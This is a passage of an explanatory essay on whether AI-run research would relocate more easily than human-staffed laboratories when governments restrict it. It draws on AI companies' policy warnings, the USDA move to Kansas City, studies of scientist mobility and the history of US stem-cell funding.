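# Can AI-run research relocate more easily than human-staffed laboratories?

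## What does it mean for research to move, and why might AI change it?

Governments sometimes forbid a line of research, or make it expensive through licences, funding rules and liability. Critics often object that the research will continue elsewhere. When research leaves a jurisdiction because the authorities there restrict it, this is usually called research flight. Legislators now hear this objection whenever they consider rules for AI development. AI also adds a new reason for it, because AI systems may come to do much of the research themselves, and unlike human researchers, they have no homes to leave.

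An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the model makes predictions about an enormous quantity of text or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the next predictions slightly better. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) describes models as software that predicts from patterns and contains no database of the training material. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute (specialised chips, with their power supply and networks) can run the model.

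Model weights are a file, but the computers that train and run the models fill very large buildings. In a submission to the US government, Anthropic (2025) projected that by 2027 training one leading model would need clusters drawing about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Running finished models for customers takes substantial additional power.

An agent is a model set up to carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Suppose a company wants to know whether a different ordering of the training data would make its models cheaper to train. An employee types in the question and sets a budget. A few hundred agents, all copies of the same model, go through earlier results, write code, start small training runs, drop the variants that do badly and write up the rest, while other copies try to reproduce the best result. The next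 morning the employee reads a four-page report and decides whether to pay for a bigger run. So far, laboratories automate parts of this process, and people step in often. AI-run research, in the full sense, means that agents do most of the work of proposing, running and interpreting experiments, with few people in charge. The output of a human-staffed laboratory, by contrast, depends mainly on the skill and presence of its scientists.

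### Four things that "moving" can mean

The employee in that picture could work in London while the cluster is in Texas and the company is registered in Delaware. So it is not obvious what would count as the project "leaving", and people who argue about research flight often mean different events.

The simplest way for research to move is for scientists to emigrate. OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most advanced AI models, and predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state because of it.

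A company can also change its legal seat, the jurisdiction where it is registered. Tesla and SpaceX reincorporated in Texas after it became easier for shareholders to approve a departure from Delaware, according to Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*. Such moves hurt Delaware, which gets about a third of its revenue from business franchise taxes, but companies can make them without relocating any experiments.

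Offshoring the work means moving experiments or computation abroad while the researchers stay where they are. In a consultation on copyright and AI, the UK government says that leading developers train their models outside the UK, in countries with clearer or more permissive rules. Copyright law applies where the copying happens, so a developer that trains abroad avoids British copyright rules without relocating anybody. Small British firms that cannot afford to train overseas do not have this option. Some of the leading developers are American and may never have trained models in Britain, so part of this example may be work that stayed away rather than work that left.

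Another possibility is growth elsewhere, in which groups already abroad expand the restricted research without anyone or anything moving. This would happen if American state laws slowed research at American laboratories and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did more of it in response.

Strictly speaking, only emigration and offshoring are research flight. But growth elsewhere can matter just as much to a government that wanted less of the research to happen anywhere.

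### The argument in premises

The case for expecting more flight from AI-run research goes roughly like this:

1. Past restrictions on research caused little research flight.
2. A main reason was that scientists would not emigrate.
3. AI-run research needs few scientists.
4. So past cases understate how much flight restrictions on AI-run research would cause.

The first two premises are claims about history, so whether they hold depends on the cases. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, relied on something like the first premise when he answered OpenAI. Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill* reports that he pointed out that the industry had also fought California's data privacy laws and that the predicted exodus of companies never happened. This precedent concerns companies and consumer data, so it supports the premise only modestly.

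The clearest statement of the third premise and the step to the conclusion is in the Inference Magazine essay on whether AI will do for mental work what the shipping container did for manufacturing. The essay centres on jurisdictional choice, a firm's freedom to pick the legal system it operates under. Firms already have considerable freedom over where they register and pay tax, but less over where they work, because their workers live in particular places. As AI agents do more of the work, a larger share of a firm's labour can "hop between datacentres". The essay's main example is science. Once AI systems can form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret data as well as the best humans, progress no longer depends on how much work the most talented people at elite universities can do. The choice of location would then depend more on available compute, electricity prices and regulation.

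The same essay lists what would still keep science where it is. People must carry out the physical experiments, since robots are not yet good enough. Existing institutions have the specialised equipment, and building a new laboratory is a nuisance. They also have what the essay calls process knowledge, which is close to what other writers call tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working with others and find hard to write down. Companies have headquarters, managers and shareholders, and need to do business in the major markets. AI coaching might weaken one of these ties. The essay quotes Carl Shulman, who researches the economics of advanced AI, on the idea that an untrained worker wearing a smartphone on a headset could follow an AI coach through skilled physical tasks. But the essay explicitly declines to predict what science will look like in the near future, and it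 considers the direction of the effect without estimating its size.

Some of these caveats do not apply to research on AI itself, because its experiments are training runs and require no manual lab work, but the caveat about equipment still applies.

The premises support the conclusion less strongly than they seem to. The second premise gives only *a* main reason, and any others may keep research in place even after scientists stop mattering. Scientists' dislike of emigration can also explain why few emigrated, but not why the work was not offshored, since offshoring lets everyone stay at home. Nor does it have any bearing on the growth of research elsewhere. If restricted research in the past mostly escaped through offshoring and growth elsewhere, AI would remove an obstacle that was not holding it back.

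### The companies' warnings

AI companies have made the most prominent predictions of flight, usually in documents that ask a government for something. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article against loosening AI rules for the sake of national security, reports one of them: OpenAI warned that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. (Regulatory arbitrage is the exploitation of differences between legal systems, typically by doing a thing where the rules are lightest.)

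Abiri cites a document that makes a narrower claim, OpenAI's March submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OpenAI, 2025). It listed among China's advantages the ability to benefit from the arbitrage that individual American states create with their own AI laws. OpenAI reasoned that these laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so only American companies would bear the burden. The submission predicted growth elsewhere without any company relocating, and it proposed that federal law shield participating companies from state rules on the most advanced models.

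OpenAI warned the UK government that if copyright holders could opt their works out of AI training, investment in infrastructure would flow to friendlier jurisdictions, talent would concentrate where training takes place, and researchers would probably leave the country. In this account, the compute moves first and people follow. If that is right, scientists' attachment to home does less to keep research in place than the second premise supposes, even before AI does any of the research. OpenAI was asking for a broad copyright exception at the time, so it had a strong incentive to make the alternative look bad.

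Anthropic's warning concerns a different input, electricity, and not rules on AI. Anthropic wrote that American developers "may be forced to relocate operations overseas" if the country does not build enough supply, and it repeated the point in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*. That submission also recommends tighter export controls on chips and certain model weights. Export controls are laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or services abroad, so tighter ones could make some relocations harder.

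These claims come from interested parties, and little has happened so far to support them. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that ChatGPT might pull out of Europe over the EU's planned AI Act, but two days later he said the company had no plans to leave (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023). Withdrawing a product from a market would not have moved any research. The prediction about SB 1047 was never tested, because California's governor vetoed the bill (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). Wiener had said that the argument "makes no sense", since the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were (NDTV, *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation*). That seems right about a company that would still want Californian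 customers, but it does not address growth elsewhere by groups that never cared about the Californian market.

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a "last-ditch" option if the state's attorney general blocked the company's restructuring, according to SFist's *OpenAI Rumored to Be Considering Move Out of California Due to Investigation* (2025). The dispute was about corporate structure rather than research rules, and an estimated $19 billion of funding depended on the outcome. OpenAI denied planning to leave. Stocktwits' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Weighs California Exit Amid State’s Scrutiny Of For-Profit Plan* adds that a move would be difficult because the company's researchers are heavily concentrated in San Francisco, which is an example of the second premise at an AI company.

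Abiri disputes all of these warnings, partly by arguing that the havens are less lax than companies imply. China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, and Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months during a mandatory security assessment. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, and much less to digital regulation. These are fair points against the cruder warnings, but the Chinese rules govern services offered to the public, which leaves open what a laboratory may do before it releases anything. Most of Abiri's other evidence, drawn from finance, car emissions and drug approval, concerns whether rules slow innovation, and the article offers little on whether people or computation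 move across borders.

### The slowest essential input

OpenAI's British warning puts the weight on the law and on where training happens, Anthropic's on electricity, and the San Francisco story on people. A simple rule helps to keep these apart. Call something an essential input if the research stops without it. A relocation then goes no faster than its slowest essential input. If *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the times it takes to move each input, or to find a substitute at the destination where that is quicker, the time *T* for the whole relocation satisfies

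*T* ≥ max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ).

The sign is "at least" because some steps have to wait for others. For example, nobody can install chips in a building until it has power.

Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory needs its model weights, which take a day to copy abroad, a cluster that takes eighteen months to build there, and three hundred scientists, who would take three years to persuade or replace. The relocation takes at least three years because the scientists are the slowest input. If agents did most of the research, and the ten people still needed could be in place within three months, the minimum would fall to eighteen months, because the cluster would then be the slowest input. It would fall to three months only if the laboratory could rent a suitable cluster abroad from the start. If the cluster took four years to build, replacing the scientists with agents would not lower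 the minimum at all.

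## Why do human-staffed laboratories move so rarely?

Individual scientists move often, and in some fields they more or less have to, so the three years that the imaginary laboratory needed for its scientists may seem too long. In *Nomad scientists and the ones left behind*, Bar, Rotblat and Rechavi (2017) complain that researchers can hardly advance in academia without moving abroad, and that those who cannot leave are often women.

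A laboratory is harder to move than a scientist because a whole group has to go to the same place at about the same time. Suppose ten people know how to do the work, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing to move. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten go is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Colleagues influence each other, so a group is more likely to go together, or to stay together, than this calculation implies. But a laboratory can easily lose someone it needs even when almost everyone is willing to move.

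### Families, grants and colleagues

The most detailed evidence on why scientists move comes from *The mobility of elite life scientists* (Azoulay, Ganguli and Graff Zivin, 2017), which followed the careers of 10,051 leading life scientists in the United States. Ganguli describes the method in *Why do scientists move and why should we care?*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper. The researchers counted moves between institutions at least 50 miles apart, far enough that the scientist probably had to move house as well as change jobs. They also collected the birth years of each scientist's children by hand, then used a regression to estimate how the likelihood of a move varied with the children's ages, the scientist's own record and the quality of colleagues nearby and far away.

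Scientists were much less likely to move while their children were between 14 and 17. Moves became more common just before the oldest child entered high school, and again once the youngest had finished. Moves of less than 50 miles showed no such pattern. A scientist who takes a job across town also changes employer, but the children keep their school and friends, so the obstacle seems to be uprooting the family rather than changing jobs. In the published version of the study, the effect is strongest for mothers.

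A scientist planning a move alone can wait a few years for their children to finish school. Waiting doesn't work for an employer who wants everyone in a new city by a set date, because any sizeable group will include someone with children in high school.

In the same data, scientists with more publications and more funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, were more likely to move, presumably because other institutions wanted them. But scientists with a *recent* NIH grant were less likely to move. Ganguli suggests that transferring federally funded research between institutions is costly, but leaves open whether this is because of the terms of the grants or the cost of moving staff and equipment.

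Scientists also stayed more often when the researchers around them were good, and left more often when there were good ones at distant institutions. *Multiscale impact of researcher mobility* cites a survey of more than 15,000 people in which better career prospects and the excellence of the new institution were the most important reasons for moving abroad. *Where Discovery Happens* (Chandra and Xu, 2025) finds that discoveries in the life sciences, measured by publications in leading journals, are heavily concentrated in particular institutions. A scientist who wants to escape a restriction without losing good colleagues may therefore have only a handful of places to go.

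Azoulay and colleagues studied only moves between American institutions. A move abroad adds a visa, a new funding system and often a new language. The Association of American Universities' list *Resources on American Researchers Leaving the United States* (2026) includes an Inside Higher Ed report on British visa costs that might deter American academics and a STAT report on how few openings there were abroad. The Azoulay study is also correlational. It shows when leading scientists tend to move, but not how many would refuse to go if their employer moved without asking them.

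### The order to move to Kansas City

The US Department of Agriculture ran something close to that experiment in 2019, when it moved most of two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City. The Economic Research Service (ERS) employs mainly economists, who study topics such as food prices, trade and farm income. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) does little research itself; its staff review proposals and pay out grants to universities and state institutions. Neither agency depends on laboratory equipment, so the move mostly tested how relocation affects staff.

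The Secretary of Agriculture announced in August 2018 that the Economic Research Service (ERS) and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) would leave Washington, and named Kansas City as their new location the following June. Staff then had about four months to decide whether to move or leave their agency, according to *Agency Relocations* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. The department planned to move 253 of 329 positions at ERS and 294 of 315 at NIFA.

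About 75% of the affected employees declined to move to Kansas City, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020). In February 2020, four months after the move took effect, ERS had 106 permanent staff and NIFA had 105, together about a third of their staff when the department chose Kansas City. The headcounts in the two reports do not match exactly, partly because the department was late entering transfers into its personnel system, but in both reports each agency lost more than half its staff.

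ERS published about half as many journal articles and research reports in fiscal 2020 as in fiscal 2018, according to Government Executive's *Although USDA Agencies that Relocated to Kansas City Have Recovered from Staff*. Its shorter outlook reports, which describe near-term prospects for particular crops and markets, held steady because a statute requires them and managers prioritized them. The agency therefore kept up its routine work but gave up some of its slower, more original research. At NIFA, the median time to process and fund a competitive grant rose from 205 to 235 days.

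By the end of fiscal 2021, two years after the move, ERS and NIFA had largely recovered. ERS had 168 economists, slightly more than before the move, and was producing about as many research reports as it had in the years before it. NIFA was processing competitive grants faster than in any of the previous five years. Each agency had 246 staff in total, down from 273 at ERS and 288 at NIFA in 2018, but both had passed those levels by June 2022.

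They were mostly different people, though:

| | ERS, 2018 | ERS, 2021 | NIFA, 2018 | NIFA, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 273 | 246 | 288 | 246 |
| With more than two years at the agency | 229 | 83 | 236 | 51 |
| With two years or less | 44 | 163 | 52 | 195 |

*Staff at the end of each fiscal year, from GAO.*

The recovery may be slightly overstated. The 2018 baseline was already low, since ERS had gone from 194 economists in 2015 to 165 by 2018. An ERS research report or journal article can take up to two years to complete, so departed staff may have begun some of the work published in 2021. A count of reports also doesn't measure their quality. The agencies recovered partly by no longer requiring everybody to work in one place. Between August 2021 and May 2022, NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote jobs, and officials told GAO that this seemed to widen the pool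 of candidates.

The department had not expected much of this. It had projected that the move would save $300 million over 15 years, but GAO found that its analysis assumed nobody would quit. The Agricultural and Applied Economics Association counted the research that would be lost to resignations and estimated that the move would instead cost between $83 million and $182 million.

This move was easier than an international one would be. Nobody needed a visa, and the employees who went kept their employer, their language and their country's laws. If three quarters refuse under those conditions, even more might refuse to emigrate.

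That does not follow, or at least not without more argument. 

Employees could easily refuse to move, because Washington has many other jobs for economists and grant managers, and some staff transferred to other agencies in the department. A scientist whose research becomes illegal at home cannot stay and continue it. The staff also had reasons to distrust the move itself. According to Government Executive, the department's leaders told managers not to collect employees' views, and the Congressional Research Service quotes the acting White House chief of staff calling the relocations "a wonderful way to streamline government". Some people may have objected more to the employer than to the city. A company that moved to escape a law could offer bonuses, and its staff might share its opinion of the law.

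So 75% is a poor forecast of how many researchers would refuse to follow a restricted laboratory abroad. The case gives a better estimate of how long it takes to replace people who refuse. A relocation needs either the old staff or adequate substitutes, and here finding substitutes took about two years. The agencies were hiring from the same national labour market, with public money, for jobs that many economists and administrators can do. A laboratory that needed rarer skills, or had to recruit in a country where few people had the skills it needed, would probably take longer.

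### What the old staff knew

New staff are slower at first partly because they lack their predecessors' tacit knowledge. A laboratory can ship its equipment and manuals, but if the people who made the equipment work stay behind, the new team has to rediscover much of what those people knew.

NIFA's budget office shows how badly losing staff can disrupt an organisation. Seven of its eight staff left in fiscal 2019. The office's work included capacity grants, which go to states and institutions under formulas written into law, so this work was highly codified. Yet by the end of March 2020, none of that year's 454 capacity grants had received a payment. In the previous three years, between 33% and 99% had received one by that date. Five budget staff from another agency helped occasionally, and nearly all the grants had received money by the end of May. A year later, with the replacements in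 post, every grant received its first payment on time.

It is hard to tell from this how much of the delay came from lost know-how and how much from a shortage of staff. The quick recovery suggests that new people can learn rule-bound administrative work within a year. Bench science is probably harder to learn, because when an experiment fails, it is often unclear which small step went wrong.

Scientists lose time when they move, even if they bring all their skills with them. *A survey of early-career researchers in Australia* quotes respondents who describe months of low productivity after a move. One wrote that in a new institute "everything is done differently and you're constantly learning the hard way". These are a few individual comments, so they don't show how large the loss usually is, but they suggest that some practical knowledge is specific to a place and group and is of little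 use elsewhere.

### Scientists or buildings?

Good scientists and good facilities end up at the same universities, so a simple comparison of universities cannot show how much each matters. Good scientists like to work at productive universities and make them more productive, and the resulting reputation brings in money for laboratories.

The economist Fabian Waldinger avoided this problem by studying two disasters that struck German and Austrian universities for reasons unrelated to trends in their departments' productivity. In 1933 the new Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents. About 15% of scientists lost their posts, including Albert Einstein, Max Born and Fritz Haber, but the losses were uneven, with many people dismissed from some departments and none from others. About a decade later, Allied bombing destroyed facilities at some universities but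 not others. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the departments that suffered each kind of loss with those that did not, shortly afterwards and over the following decades.

He expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely output normally varies. In the short run, losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by about 0.05. *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (Waldinger, 2012), an earlier summary of the work, reports that the bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but that departments which had lost people still produced less almost fifty years after the dismissals. Losing the most eminent scientists did the most damage, because they attract other successful scientists.

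This seems to conflict with Kansas City, where new staff restored output in two years. The most likely explanation is that the Kansas City staff were easier to replace. Many trained economists can write a report on the dairy market, but in 1933 nobody comparable to Einstein was available to take his place, and the young physicists who might have come to work with him went elsewhere. The outcomes also differ, since the number of reports can recover even if the best work does not. If this is right, a laboratory depends more on particular people as its research gets closer to the frontier.

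Waldinger is unsure how far the result applies today, because science now relies much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators. A physics department in the 1930s could do much of its work with blackboards and modest instruments. In a field that needs a machine costing billions, losing a tenth of the facilities might lower output by much more than 0.05 standard deviations, and rebuilding them elsewhere might take longer than hiring. The study also measures only what the old location loses, not how quickly the exiles became productive in their new countries. Because they were driven out, their moves are not evidence of how willing scientists are to emigrate.

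### How many American scientists have left since 2025?

Scientists' willingness to move is easier to study in the United States after early 2025, when the federal government cut science funding and tightened visa rules. These measures weakened two of the ties that keep scientists in place, though they did not ban any line of research. Researchers have since measured whether scientists said they would move and, to some extent, whether they did.

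The most quoted figure is that 75% of American scientists were considering leaving. Michigan Public (2026) traces it to a March 2025 survey of more than 1,600 scientists, which Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad* identifies as a poll by the journal Nature. Among the 1,030 postdocs and PhD students who responded, 803 were considering a move. The figure covers only people who chose to answer, and worried scientists were probably keener to do so. It also counts people who were only considering a move, which requires no commitment to make one.

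In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) asked 916 PhD students and postdocs in biomedicine a more careful question. The respondents came from 770 laboratories at 134 institutions, according to Agarwal's *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*. The share who thought they were likely to stay in the United States was 21 percentage points lower than the share who said they had thought so six months earlier.

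Applying for a job abroad is a step closer to leaving. Michigan Public reports that American scientists sent nearly a third more applications abroad in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. But one person can send ten applications, and most applications fail.

The best count of actual departures covers a small group, new physics PhDs. Every winter the American Institute of Physics asks the previous academic year's graduates where they live. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that the share of non-citizens who had left the country rose from about 16% for the class of 2023–24 to about 29% for the class of 2024–25, the largest one-year increase in the institute's thirty years of data. Among US citizens, the share rose from about 5% to almost 12% over two years.

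The increase is real and suggests that the surveys reflected more than talk, but it is much smaller than 75%. The biomedical survey is a fairer comparison. Mulvey reports that willingness to stay fell by 15.8 points among citizens and 30.8 among non-citizens (he writes "%", but percentage points fit the overall result better). Departures among physicists rose by roughly 7 and 13 points respectively, a bit less than half as much. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the fields differ and some people who meant to leave may still do so.

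New PhDs are also among the most mobile scientists. They have to find a new job anyway, few have teenage children, and none has a laboratory to move. For non-citizens, leaving may mean going home, in which case family ties encourage them to leave. The survey did not ask for reasons.

There is much less evidence about established scientists. An article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Trump science funding cuts sending scientists abroad* (2026) says that no precise tally exists. It cites an estimate that 95,000 employees left federal science agencies between September 2024 and December 2025, but most of them may well still live in the United States. The available counts are small. Times Higher Education's *‘Very difficult moment’ prompts flight of US scientists to China* (2025) reports that at least 85 scientists working in the United States took full-time posts at Chinese institutions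 between the start of 2024 and November 2025. The AAU list includes a Nature headline from February 2026 about "dozens" of researchers moving to France.

AI researchers seem to have stayed put as well, at least until 2025. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* describes a study of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, conducted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities. China was an obvious alternative with a large AI industry, and relations between the two governments were poor for most of the period. But nobody had restricted these researchers' work, and American institutions had much to offer them.

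Scientists unhappy with conditions at home can also give up research without moving. In the survey by Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, the share of young scientists who expected to remain in academia fell by 22 percentage points, about as much as the share who expected to remain in the country. Most of the Department of Agriculture staff who refused to move to Kansas City also left their agency, and much of their research went undone for a while. When scientists will not move, a restriction may therefore reduce the amount of research unless somebody finds a way to send the work abroad without them, a choice that stem-cell researchers faced in the 2000s.

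## When research was restricted, did the scientists leave or did the work?

Embryonic stem cells come from very early embryos. They can divide repeatedly in a dish and develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, so medical researchers hoped to use them to replace damaged tissue. Obtaining them usually meant destroying the embryo, which many Americans thought was wrong. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. He used money from the company Geron because Congress had forbidden the government to fund research that creates or destroys human embryos.

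### What the government restricted

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on human embryonic cell lines that already existed, but not on any created later. (A cell line is a population of cells that laboratories keep growing and can share. Each of these lines came from one embryo.) The policy restricted only federal funding, so companies, charities, universities and states could still spend their own money on new lines. The policy lasted until March 2009.

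Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) point out in *Growing Stem Cells* that this policy provided the first federal grants to the field, since the Clinton administration had invited applications but awarded none. Scientists saw it as a restriction because they had expected more. Under guidelines from August 2000, federal money would also have covered research on new lines, as long as somebody else paid to create them.

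The limits mattered because most basic biomedical research at American universities runs on NIH grants. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) reports that Bush had promised more than sixty eligible lines, but that there were only 21 five years later. All of them had been grown on mouse cells, which made them harder to use in medicine, and they developed serious abnormalities as they aged. A laboratory with federal grants also had to keep any work on newer lines separate. Arnold Kriegstein, who ran the stem-cell institute at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), said the alternative to new facilities was to account for every expense, which he called "a nightmare", according to Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush*.

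An American scientist who wanted to study new cell lines could therefore emigrate, find other funding at home, work with someone abroad who had funding and cells, or study something else.

### The exodus that people expected

The best-known emigrant was Roger Pedersen, a professor of reproductive genetics at UCSF. In July 2001 he announced that he would move to Cambridge University in September to continue his research "with public support", according to Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001). In April he had been forced to suspend privately funded work on campus to create new stem-cell lines. Britain's Medical Research Council fast-tracked a grant for him under a scheme that offered leading foreign researchers up to £1 million without a detailed proposal. The council had also brought a stem-cell researcher from Harvard to Oxford, and said several others had approached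 it.

Pedersen's move is a slightly awkward example of a scientist leaving because of the Bush policy, since he decided to go before the policy existed. Levine says political uncertainty was a key reason. The British offer must have helped too, because it came with funding.

The best evidence on whether many others followed comes from a study that traced researchers from 1998 to 2008 through MEDLINE, a database of papers in medicine and the life sciences. It compared the addresses on each scientist's papers in the two years before a given date with those in the two years after, and counted a change of city as a move. It identified scientists who worked on human embryonic stem cells from titles and abstracts, and compared them with other stem-cell researchers and with life scientists who did not work on stem cells. The main results concern where scientists went, among those who moved.

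Until 2002, human embryonic stem cell researchers who moved were about as likely to go abroad as other life scientists who moved. Their share going abroad jumped in 2003 but soon fell back, and after 2005 it tended to be lower than among life scientists in general. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, even in 2003. But the 2003 spike does appear in a separate comparison with researchers who worked on other stem cells, whose funding the policy did not affect. So the policy probably pushed a few people abroad, but there is no sign of a lasting exodus.

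The movement towards California is clearer. In November 2004 the state's voters approved Proposition 71, which promised about $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. Among human embryonic stem-cell researchers outside California who moved to another city, the share who moved to California rose from 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006. Researchers already in the state also became less likely to leave.

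The study suggests that California took in people who might otherwise have emigrated. That is plausible, but part of the pattern arises because a mover who goes abroad cannot also go to California. The starting point was also unusually low. The normal share for life scientists was about 7%, and the share for stem-cell researchers returned to that level after 2006. The peak was brief and about five points above normal.

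The study also counts only people who went on to publish embryonic stem-cell research, so it misses, for example, a graduate student who looked at the funding rules in 2002 and decided to work on something else.

Many of the people who moved to California must have done so for state funding that had been promised but not yet paid. Lawsuits delayed the sale of the state's bonds, and its new stem-cell institute made its first grants, worth just $12.1 million, in April 2006. But Robert Klein, the main force behind Proposition 71, told Capitol Weekly that researchers in California had access to $200 million of mostly private money even without the state funding.

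### Offers and intentions

Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed stem-cell scientists in the autumn of 2005 and biomedical scientists in less controversial fields a few months later. He published the job-offer results in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), which California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes at length. Heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have received a job offer in the previous twelve months, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. An estimated 12% had offers from both the United States and abroad. About 34% of the offers stem-cell scientists reported were for positions in California, compared with 11% in the other fields.

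The ratio of 5.3 may rest on very few cases. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* quotes the article's own warning that there were "too few international offers" for firm conclusions. An offer also shows only that a foreign institution wants a scientist, not that the scientist wants to go. California had voted for its programme about a year before the survey, so the results are weak evidence of how scientists would have behaved if no American state had stepped in.

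Levine also found that 34% of laboratory heads in stem-cell research thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% in other fields. Restrictive state laws seem to have contributed to this difference. On a ten-point scale of how likely they were to leave, stem-cell scientists in restrictive states scored about one point higher than one would expect from their field, state and personal characteristics. But only 35% of the stem-cell scientists he contacted gave usable answers, and those considering a move may have been more likely to respond.

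Most of the scientists do not seem to have chosen where to work mainly because of policy. When Levine asked which of eight possible reasons for a move mattered most, nearly 37% of laboratory heads chose the network of collaborators at the new place, and 15% chose state funding for stem-cell research. Younger stem-cell scientists were more likely than their peers in other fields to name a foreign country as their preferred destination (21% against 7%), but Levine thinks this probably reflects how many of them came from abroad.

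*Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* finds that a permissive law helped to predict a country's appeal to these scientists. Among scientists in the United States, however, China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora. "Given a choice, most scientists would prefer to stay in the country," Levine told Capitol Weekly.

### Where the papers came from

Counting people misses research that moved without them. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted papers instead. They found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published between 1999 and 2010, and recorded every author's country. For comparison, they did the same for other stem-cell research and for RNA interference, a gene-silencing method that became a busy field at about the same time.

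They also sorted countries by policy. Ten, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy, had constrained the research itself, usually by making at least some of it illegal. Another 34, including Britain, Israel, Singapore and South Korea, had flexible rules. They put the United States in a category of its own.

| Share of papers | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
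| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |

*Shares for 1999–2010 (RNA interference: 1998–2010), from Vakili and colleagues.*

The American share was at least as high as in the comparison fields, and Vakili and colleagues conclude that the policy had no significant effect on total American research. The constrained countries' share was less than half of what their other research would suggest. Restricting the research itself seems to have reduced it much more than withholding one source of funding did. Because the figures count papers, they do not show whether German scientists left, changed topic or never entered the field.

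The flexible countries could have reached their 54% share without any research moving there from constrained countries, because when the constrained countries do less, every other country's share rises even if nobody else does more. The United States and the flexible countries together had 88% of the papers. Splitting that 88% between them in the same proportions as other stem-cell research gives the United States about 35% and the flexible countries about 53%, almost exactly what they had. This comparison shows no sign that the flexible countries took over research that others had given up.

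The result changes when RNA interference is the comparison. Splitting the 88% in that field's proportions gives expected shares of about 42% for the United States and about 46% for the flexible countries. The United States did considerably worse than this, and the flexible countries did better. So the reassuring finding about American research depends a lot on the choice of comparison.

### How far American research fell behind

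Furman and colleagues argue for using RNA interference as the comparison field because their interviews suggested that hardly anyone moved between it and stem cell research. Mouse and adult stem cell research are less suitable comparisons because a laboratory that lost funding for human embryonic stem cells could switch to them, so the policy may have affected those fields too.

The researchers started with 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, and counted how many later papers cited them each year, separately for American and foreign authors. They then tested whether American follow-up work on embryonic stem cells had fallen behind foreign work by more than it had in RNA interference. This difference-in-differences estimate removes trends that the two fields share, such as the general growth of science outside the United States.

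American output averaged 35–40% below the expected level. The gap was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable. When Furman and colleagues used other stem-cell research as the comparison instead, they found a significant American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. Both studies describe an early lag followed by a recovery, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest.

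The timing is odd because output was already about 51% below expectations in 2001, although Bush announced the policy in August of that year and research in this field takes roughly six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues attribute the early shortfall to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, and acknowledge that unobserved factors may have contributed. The estimate also compares American output with the rest of the world's, so faster growth in Israel or Singapore would widen the gap even if American laboratories published as much as before.

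### Who paid for the recovery?

Researchers at the 25 leading American universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 but then caught up almost completely, while those at other institutions recovered only in part. Furman and colleagues think private money made the difference, because famous universities could raise it more easily. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept the restricted work physically apart from anything supported by federal grants. Organising this took time, which may be one reason the recovery did not start sooner.

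State money probably mattered later. Levine (2007) writes that states wanted to get around the federal limits and to recruit and keep scientists and biotechnology firms. But New Jersey awarded the first state grants in December 2005, when American research had already begun to catch up. Vakili and colleagues put state support at $250 million in 2007, though only a limited fraction of the money states had approved had become research grants by then.

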